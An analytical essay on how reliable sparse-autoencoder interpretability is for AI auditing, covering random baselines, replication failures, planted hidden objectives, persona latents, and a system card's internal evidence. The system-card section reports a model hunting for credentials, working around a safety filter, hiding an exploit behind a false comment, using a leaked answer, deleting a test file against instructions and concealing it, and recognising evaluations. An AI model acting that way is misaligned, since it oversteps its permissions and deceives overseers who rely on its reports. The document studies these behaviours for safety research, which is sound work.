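- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder stays random, so what makes each latent fire is arbitrary. Only the directions can learn.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

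They scored all the versions in four ways. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The label score again measures how well labels predict firing, with guessing at 0.5. Sparse probing uses the best one or five latents to classify texts by, for example, profession or sentiment. Causal editing swaps in latent values from another word to change one fact and nothing else, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. These are the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

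| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE had an average label score of 0.90, and the Soft-Frozen SAE averaged 0.88. With the Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, though some of those had quite abstract labels.

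Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Those figures use whichever baseline did best on each measure. The Frozen Decoder scores nearly as well as the trained SAE on one-latent probing but far worse on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. Across two SAE designs and three layers in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect.

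The editing score also has a high baseline. An edit that does nothing should get about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE that explained none of the variation in the activations scored 0.485 and its trained counterpart scored 0.527, so the score barely separates a working SAE from a broken one at that layer. The separation is clearer at layer 12 of Gemma, where the Frozen Decoder had less than half of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing.

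The strongest result for the sceptics is therefore the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and how much it proves depends on how random it really is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate the chance that a given true feature lies within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 starting directions, in a space of 2,304 dimensions. It is at most

$$73{,}728 \times e^{-2304 \times 0.8^2 / 2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316}$$

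So the Soft-Frozen SAE almost certainly cannot represent the true features exactly, but it can move towards them. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and training can point that part anywhere. The direction can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, while two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the reachable cosine to about 0.3, yet the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, so partial alignment is apparently enough. In both decoder baselines, the encoder also learns freely, and it determines when a latent fires, which the label score depends on.

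In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Korznikov and colleagues trained four SAE designs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well without finding the features that make them up. The fourth, TopK, recovered far more, but its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one on real activations. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones. The same three designs also did poorly on a more realistic synthetic benchmark with correlated features, where the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match in the dictionary was between 0.31 and 0.50.

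The paper's conclusions about SAEs vary in strength. Its abstract concludes that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", while its discussion calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods and not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm. The abstract listed for the ICML 2026 conference has only the milder conclusion, that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports the milder version better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard test suite from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests. Using controls that included SAEs with random weights and a perfect artificial one, Chanin found that two of the suite's metrics should not be used at all and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed. Similar scores on such noisy metrics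 are weak evidence that the things being compared are equal.

### Retraining from a different random start

A milder control changes only the random numbers from which the SAE's training starts. If latents are the model's own concepts, a second run should find the same ones. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script passed this test, but many latents don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of two SAEs as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared for a larger SAE with 131,000 latents. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

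Some of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Any single SAE therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training, and the older ReLU design was more stable than TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing the activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses.

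A larger study found a less serious problem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, a small older language model. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most latents came back either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable latents hurt the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The study used that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. Labels of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

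The unstable latents also repeatedly fell in the same region of activation space. A flat surface can be described with many different pairs of axes, and the SAEs seem to have learned the same surface each time but with different axes, so an individual latent there is partly an accident of training.

Some newer SAEs do better on this control. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations about as well. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added penalties on the weights, which made runs share more latents and made steering more reliable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls consistent results on retraining a "bare minimum" requirement. That seems right, but stability is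 not enough by itself, because an SAE could find the same single-token latents in a random network every time. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new design, but no comparison with those baselines has been published for either of the two designs above.

### Coffee, coffins and Llama 3.1

A control test shows how much to trust a method on average, but not what goes wrong with a particular latent. A replication published in January 2026 is more helpful for that. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat the main results of Templeton and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers.

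The basic checks supported the labels. A latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Latents for sadness and list-making also behaved as their labels suggested.

Other latents did not match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent for Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals". One for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" alone but did fire on "cup of poison". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

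Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee latents from a single layer. For each latent, they picked ten terms that should fit its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for café culture. Only two of the five latents responded to their own terms more strongly than the other four did, and assigning the labels at random would produce one such match on average. The effects of steering also changed with small changes in strength. A tennis latent changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A latent about coffee and health made the model mention coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6, and damaged its grammar at 8.

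These are hand-picked cases from one fairly small model, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety. They want researchers to focus less on which inputs make a latent fire and more on how changing it affects the output. In the coffin example, the label was wrong, but the latent had a consistent effect on what the model wrote, and the steering experiment helped to reveal what the latent really was.

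### What this does to an alarming finding

Suppose a company reports that a latent labelled "deception" fired while its model was answering an auditor's questions. Judging the report requires the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model is deceiving than if it is honest. If the latent fires in 80% of deceptive conversations and 20% of honest ones, the ratio is 4. A probe that fires in 95% of deceptive conversations and 5% of honest ones has a ratio of 19. The probe is the better detector, but the latent firing is still a reason to worry more.

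If the latent also fires in 80% of honest conversations, perhaps because it responds to being questioned, the ratio is 1 and the finding should not change anyone's mind. Failing a control test is therefore worse for an alarming finding than losing to a probe, which makes the finding weaker evidence than it could have been. A finding that fails the relevant control may be no evidence of the trait.

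The experiments above mostly measure averages over randomly chosen latents, so they don't show that any particular deception latent has a ratio of 1. They do show that a plausible label and a good label score can't rule out that ratio. The danger grows when someone searches a dictionary of millions of latents for a sinister one, because some of that many will fit by luck, as the spots in the salmon's brain did. Korznikov and colleagues similarly say of probing that, with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

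Investigators can restore the finding's value by testing whether it predicts new cases. They fix the latent and the firing threshold, then collect new conversations, some in which the model deceives and some in which it honestly discusses lying or writes fiction about it. If the latent separates the two groups, luck in the original search is no longer a good explanation for the finding. The result also doesn't depend on whether another training run would have found the same latent or whether the label was well written. The test estimates the likelihood ratio directly, at least for the kinds of deception that the investigators can recognise independently of the latent.

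The other way is to intervene. If turning the latent down makes deceptive answers rarer, and turning it up makes them more common, the direction has some influence on the behaviour. This needs a control as well, since Korznikov and colleagues got respectable editing scores from partly random SAEs. A fair comparison is with other latents that fire about as often and as strongly. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, compares its latents with matched random ones. Its results suggest that an effect can be reproducible even when the individual latents are not. Only 1–2% of its latents recurred closely across SAE training runs, but for four of the six equations, its measure of how localised the latents' causal effects were was stable across retrained networks.

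Interventions can mislead in other ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that large networks often have several routes to the same output, so switching off a part that matters may change nothing because another part compensates. An intervention can also push the network along a route it does not normally use, and some causal methods have found neat explanations even in random networks. The absence of an effect is therefore only weak evidence that a part is unimportant. Positive results are most convincing when they hold in new situations and beat a randomised control.

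Such controls often take little compute. According to the paper, some of them, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, need no retraining and take about as much compute as running the model once. A finding has at most a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the results of all 20 randomised runs by luck, which is just under the usual 5% threshold.

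## Audits and safety reports that drew on model internals

To test whether internal evidence can expose a hidden problem, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic planted one in a model and asked people to find it, as described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted objective concerned reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The resulting model tailored its answers to the supposed flaws, even where this made the answers worse for the user.

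Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three could study its internals and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and did not identify it. The successful teams used SAEs, searches through the training data, and prompts designed to elicit the objective. Because they had the data as well as the SAEs, the game is better evidence that access helps than that any one method does. A team that finds an odd document about reward models in the data has much the same lead as a team that finds an SAE latent for the topic.

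The teams examined only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so the exercise didn't measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a clean model or miss some other trait. A planted objective may also be unusually easy to find. The invented documents discuss the same flaws repeatedly, which favors a compact representation in the model and gives auditors a distinctive topic to look for. Unwanted behavior that builds up over ordinary training might come from thousands of unremarkable examples. The teams also knew they were playing an auditing game, which gave them a reason to keep looking if the first tests turned up nothing.

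### Latents for a toxic persona

Harmful traits can also appear without anyone planting them directly. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used an SAE to look for the cause. The researchers compared latents before and after the fine-tuning, then steered the original model with candidate latents to see which made it misbehave. Latent number 10 had the strongest effect.

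The researchers then checked what this latent represented. The training texts on which it fired most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it fired most on those that try to give the assistant a different identity. The researchers also read what the model wrote when they activated the latent artificially. They named it the "toxic persona" latent because it repeatedly fired on texts involving distinct characters. Most latents are labeled on much less evidence. Still, the evidence is stronger for toxic speech than for a toxic *persona*, since quotations from villains contain both.

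Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn later found the same pattern in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened latents related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single latents made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misbehavior. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these latents, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

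This is some of the best evidence that SAE latents can affect a model's behaviour. The effect runs in both directions and does not depend on one model or one company's SAE. But the researchers in both studies had deliberately misaligned the models. They knew which model was misaligned, could compare it with an earlier version, and could see the misbehaviour in its answers. A developer examining a new model usually has earlier versions too, but does not know whether there is anything to find. And if latents of this kind come from stories about villains, an auditor may also find them in a harmless model, as with latents for deception.

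### What Anthropic looked at inside Claude Mythos Preview

Developers describe a new model and its safety tests in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, has about 30 pages on the model's internals, and the traits it examines were ones nobody had planted. Anthropic judged the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every measure it had, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk, because it was more capable and people supervised it less closely. On rare occasions, early versions had taken reckless shortcuts and then hidden what they had done.

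Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It also computed directions for emotions and personality traits by subtracting one set of activations from another, and used both kinds of direction for steering. The newest tool was the activation verbalizer, a version of Mythos Preview trained to describe in words the content of the activations at one token. Anthropic warned that these descriptions may contain made-up details, but it counted a concept as solidly supported if the descriptions mentioned it repeatedly, especially across several tokens. Repetition guards against random errors, but it helps less if the verbalizer's descriptions consistently overstate what the activations contain in certain situations.

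The most alarming episodes came from earlier versions of the model. The table sets what people could see in the model's actions and text beside what Anthropic found inside:

| Episode | Visible in actions and text | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search for credentials | Lacking credentials to finish a task, the model searched for them in places it had no reason to open | Latents for security risks and risky code; the verbalizer called the activity risky |
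| Blocked permission | The model agreed that a safety filter had been right to block it, then tried a workaround, which the filter also blocked | Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violation; the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate |
| Self-erasing exploit | The model called its plan "sneaky" and made the exploit remove itself, with a comment giving an innocent reason | Latents for concealment and manipulation; the verbalizer mentioned avoiding detection |
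| Leaked answer | The model came across a forbidden answer, used it, and reasoned openly about not looking too precise | Latents for cheating and avoiding suspicion, but none of concern when it wrote the query that exposed the answer |
| Deleted test | The model deleted a test file after instructions not to modify test files, and did not report it | The verbalizer mentioned worry about grading; a latent for knowingly breaking rules fired |

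In each of these episodes, the behaviour alone would have justified an investigation. The internal evidence mostly concerns what the model "knew", and how much it adds varies. It adds little in the case of the leaked answer, because the model had written out its reason for disguising its precision. It adds more in the case of the self-erasing exploit, because the model's comment gave a plausible innocent explanation, that it was keeping later file comparisons clean. The latents for concealment and the verbalizer's descriptions are both evidence against that explanation, but they are not fully independent because both come from the same model's activations.

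Some of the interpretations have weaker support. In the leaked-answer case, latents related to "just following orders" and to excuses for theft fired when the model called its access unintentional. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model regarded its own explanation as somewhat disingenuous. But Anthropic also concluded that the access was accidental, partly because no alarming latents fired at the start. A latent for excuses could fire just as easily when the excuse is true.

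### Summaries and details

Anthropic worded the finding more strongly in its summary than in its analysis. Near the start of the alignment assessment, it described three cover-up episodes and wrote that internal evidence indicated the models were "aware their actions were deceptive", even where their text left this ambiguous. One of the three appears to be the blocked-permission episode. Anthropic analysed that episode about 60 pages later and found that the verbalizer's output described the workaround as the right thing to do. It concluded that the latents tracked the model's circumvention of a check, but not a belief that this was wrong. Anthropic also wrote that neither method gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong when it searched for credentials.

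Those careful statements are the ones a policymaker would be least likely to see. "The model knew it was deceiving us" and "latents for secrecy fired while the model worked around a filter" could both describe the same few minutes of activity. The second description leaves open whether the model was representing its own intention, the nature of the code it was writing, or how an observer would see it.

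According to the summary, Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and none from the final version of the model. Anthropic cautioned that the rate could be higher in other kinds of use. It withheld the model from general release largely because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, rather than these episodes.

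### Leads from monitoring during training

In most of the episodes above, Anthropic started with the model's behaviour and examined its internals afterwards. It also tried the reverse order, using latents to find transcripts for people to read. It chose latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. The system flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation in it was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

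This produced several leads. A latent for strategic manipulation fired as the model searched a computer's files for the grading criteria for its task, which it eventually found. Latents for stealthy investigation and security bypass fired when the model was supposed to work in a web browser but found another way to run commands. In a third transcript, a latent for guilt fired as the model emptied some files. The task required deleting them, but a bug had left the model without a tool for that, so its solution was valid. Anthropic worried that rewarding this solution might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represented as moral ones.

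As with DeepMind's question-mark latent, people could check each lead against the transcript of what the model had done, without trusting the SAE. The flags alone are weaker evidence, because each latent is designed to flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the reference set, however well the model behaves. If Anthropic had used 50 independent latents, about 40% of such transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). The system therefore relies heavily on sorting and human review. Anthropic described a few examples "out of many more" but did not publish how many flags turned out to be harmless. It also did not compare the system with a cheaper one, such as asking a language model to read the same transcripts, though the record of SAEs against simpler methods is a reason to want that comparison. The successes also do not show how many bad transcripts set off no latent.

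### Turning latents up and down

Anthropic also tested whether some of these directions influence the model's behavior. It cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue from there many times with different steering.

Unexpectedly, steering towards calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. Steering towards traits such as caution and perfectionism also made them less common. Anthropic's explanation is that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and reason first. Even without steering, activations for positive emotions tended to be higher just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for reasoning in similar transcripts. Because both experiments link positive emotions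 to destructive actions, this is one of the better-supported findings in the card.

The results of steering the latent for "unsafe and risky code" are a reason for caution about using steering as a lie detector. In the episode where the model was hunting for credentials, turning the latent either down or up reduced the hunting. When it was turned down, the model carried on with the task by ordinary means, and when it was turned up, the model recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a large one made it rarer. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the transgression and disapproval of it.

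So a test that accepts a deception latent as genuine only if amplifying it makes the model more deceptive could reject a very important latent. A latent for wrongdoing can also fire strongly before the model refuses. A report that gives only the latent's label and activation omits what the model did next, which is what policymakers most need to know.

Anthropic had less success tracing the bad behaviour back to training. The effects of individual latents often changed during training, so an increase in a latent's activation did not reliably explain why a behaviour became more common. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for telltale phrases and commands found the examples that had reinforced the behaviour. This result is modest but easier to act on than a change in a latent's effects, because developers can remove or change training examples.

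### Whether the model recognises a test

The finding from model internals with the widest consequences concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic reported evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

To get this figure, Anthropic removed scenarios that mentioned testing and applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's replies. It then had the descriptions graded for signs that the model took the situation for a test. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, mostly unspoken. About 29% of conversations contained unspoken awareness at some point. So did a majority of investigations, which can include several conversations, though some investigations end with an open discussion of the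 test. A news report could therefore accurately give the rate as 8%, 29% or "most", depending on whether it counted replies, conversations or investigations.

As a control, Anthropic ran the verbalizer on about 2,700 replies from internal Claude Code sessions, and it indicated awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. These sessions were not tests, so the seven were presumably false alarms, and the figure is the closest the card comes to a false-alarm rate. But routine programming sessions differ from behavioural tests in many ways besides being real. The tests included an obviously contrived scenario, a fictional online black market offering weapons-grade uranium. Anthropic noted that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

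When the verbalizer describes a uranium sale as looking like a safety test, that might also be its own inference rather than the examined model's, because the verbalizer is itself a version of Mythos Preview and the activations it reads carry information about the scenario. Anthropic built a second method that could help settle this, a probe made by subtracting activations on ordinary prompts from activations on prompts framed as tests. It described the probe as somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The four examples published in detail are ones where both methods agreed, so they are probably more convincing than the average flagged case.

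Steering gave a more useful check. Anthropic suppressed directions in the model's activations for recognising tests, for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when watched, and suppressed unrelated directions as a control. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, and the model less often mentioned being tested. Most of the increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The misalignment rate stayed below the rates of two earlier, unsteered Claude models. This counts against the worst case, in which an otherwise deceptive model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. However, the result comes from an early version of the model, and it counts only to the extent that the three directions captured what the model uses to recognise tests.

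### From latents to written descriptions

The verbalizer mattered more than the SAE for two important findings. It provided the main figures on evaluation awareness and the main evidence that the model sometimes reasoned, without writing it down, about how a grader would score its work. In the deleted-test episode, the verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but the SAE showed no latent for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that its SAE was too small or otherwise too limited to have learned the relevant latent.

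That may well be right, since the instructions told the model that most of its reward depended on passing certain tests, so it might be expected to represent grading somewhere. But if an active latent is treated as evidence of a trait and a missing latent is blamed on the SAE, then SAE results can only increase suspicion. Anthropic also said it had not tested whether the model's unspoken thoughts about grading affected its behavior.

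The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, has a similar section on internals that begins by referring to the methods used on Mythos Preview. Anthropic has also developed *natural language autoencoders*, which build on the idea of translating activations into words. They are named by analogy with SAEs, but their intermediate code is ordinary text that a version of Claude writes about its own activations. This removes the need to label latents, a step where much went wrong in earlier tests, but raises the question of whether fluent text is accurate.

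The new method gave researchers a lead they could confirm when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages for unknown reasons. The natural language autoencoders helped them find the training data responsible, and both the fault and its cause, once found, could be checked without the method. In the other case that Anthropic highlights, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while thinking about how to avoid detection. That case is more alarming but harder to check, because the cheating is on record while the only evidence of the thinking comes from the autoencoders.

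### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and other models and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. One of its main claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments for this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models had, and the alignment assessment. Internal evidence of the kind in the Mythos Preview card is only one part of the fourth argument. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

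METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe their review as relatively lightweight (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for this review. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

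Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do. They gave less credit to safeguards or to alignment training. Their conclusion therefore did not rest mainly on interpretability, since a finding about a model's motives matters less if the model could not do catastrophic damage anyway. This reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there was one.

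The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Legislators who rely on published reports see only the examples that a developer chose to include.

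## Arguments about whether networks have readable parts

How much audits can improve depends partly on what neural networks are like inside. Better versions of today's tools might eventually find a model's hidden motive, but only if its behaviour comes from parts that each do something people can describe. Researchers have publicly disagreed about whether networks have such parts. In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the search for readable parts misguided, and in October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued that the parts had been readable all along.

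### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections and the whole behaves in ways that no component does on its own. Meteorologists don't track molecules to predict the weather, and few psychologists explain a decision in terms of individual neurons. People often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is only an assumption that a model's reasoning follows steps a person could understand.

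The weather example supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Forecasters ignore molecules, but their computer models divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. That is a mechanistic explanation with sensibly chosen parts. Complexity is a reason to avoid parts that are too small, and the right size for a language model is an open question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons, features, circuits (groups of components that together perform a computation) and activity patterns across many neurons as compatible descriptions at different scales.

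Christopher Potts, a Stanford interpretability researcher, gives a more optimistic answer to this kind of scepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. The comparison is fair with respect to access, since researchers can record every number in a network and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a cell. But people designed only the training procedure and the overall layout, and training produced the parts in dispute.

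Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long, or under a kilobyte, which is less than a billionth of the size. If a paragraph captured what the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could explain how a network recognises a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem ages ago.

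This seems right about any single explanation of a whole model. Auditors usually ask narrower questions, such as why the model deleted a particular file, and some of those may have short answers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for small groups of neurons that matter together. In one case, the researchers kept six neurons, plus four that are always on, and removed the contributions of all other neurons in the same six layers. The model's predictions barely changed. The median KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, was 0.053, where 0 means identical. But many prompts remained unexplained, perhaps because the method missed the right neurons or because no small group was responsible.

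The argument from edge cases is harder to answer. A short explanation has to leave things out, most likely the rare situations that no simple rule covers. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that these situations are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that is right about 99% of a model's behaviour could be wrong about all the behaviour that a safety auditor cares about. This is a strong objection to using interpretability to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to using it to find faults, because a partial explanation can still expose a real fault. DeepMind's latent for question marks explained very little about Gemma but revealed a flaw in the training data.

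### The record of past methods

The essay supports these arguments by listing methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, generates images that strongly activate a neuron, but the images are often abstract and strange unless someone has picked the good ones. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, but a 2020 paper found that such maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but it vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The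 last item is SAEs, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Saliency maps point to parts of the input, so their failure is weak evidence about whether networks have readable parts inside. The BERT and Chinchilla results are more damaging, because researchers had found what looked like an internal mechanism and it generalized poorly to new data. The SAE latent for "living room" failed in the same way when it did not activate on French sentences.

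Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Potts thinks this kind of judgement is unfair and lists improvements from interpretability research. For example, in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing an image classifier to build a better one, and the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. On safety, however, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis and fixed the problem through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals helped. In August 2025, Potts wrote that there was still no safety success story to point to. A small one came later, when Anthropic's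 tools led researchers to the training data that made Claude answer in the wrong language.

### Representation engineering also looks inside

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to study what happens inside models, but they prefer a top-down method called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers start with a high-level trait such as honesty and look for a pattern across many neurons that goes with it. A simple way to find one is to subtract the model's average activations on dishonest statements from its average activations on honest ones, which is the difference-in-means method used in AxBench. Researchers can then use this direction to detect the trait or to steer the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the approach has made models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less able to use dangerous knowledge. They also cite the finding that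 removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour very little, which suggests to them that individual components matter less than how they are organised.

The essay criticises attempts to trace behaviour to specific neurons and circuits. It describes representation engineering as manipulating "model internals", so it gives a legislator no reason to dismiss an alarming finding merely because it came from inside a model. Sharkey and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability more broadly and count probes as part of it. Under their definition, much of the top-down approach belongs to the field that the essay criticises.

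The essay's objections also apply to representation engineering. A single direction for honesty is a far more drastic compression than a dictionary of millions of latents, and it averages over the odd cases that a finer description might preserve. Researchers compute the direction from examples they choose, so it may capture typical wording instead of the trait, as happened with the probes that Wang and colleagues examined. In AxBench, directions of this kind were very good at detecting concepts but much weaker than prompting at steering. The method's main advantages are that it takes little compute and often detects concepts well. It doesn't provide the full explanation that mechanistic interpretability was supposed to deliver, but Hendrycks and Hiscott don't think safety requires one.

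### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, made a narrower criticism in 2024. Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions in activation space, for which there is plenty of evidence, but doubted what Smith called the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network represents everything it knows this way and that each direction has one simple meaning. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the model completely, and someone could check the model's safety by going through the entries. Smith suspected that few researchers would defend the hypothesis outright but that many of their plans depended on it.

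One problem is that "one simple meaning" is hard to define. It is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and whether a network should have separate directions for "dog" and "greyhound". A larger dictionary can make the problem worse. Suppose a model uses six directions, one for each of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with more latents than it needs might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. It would reconstruct the activations well, but its latents would not show that the model handles colour and shape independently.

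Some of a model's internal quantities may also have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a loop counter records how many times a step has run, and nobody could work out its purpose from the program's inputs and outputs alone. Researchers usually label latents by reading the texts that activate them, so they could easily mislabel a latent that represents such a quantity. Even a correct label may explain little, because saying that a network uses an Arabic latent to recognise Arabic doesn't explain how it recognises Arabic.

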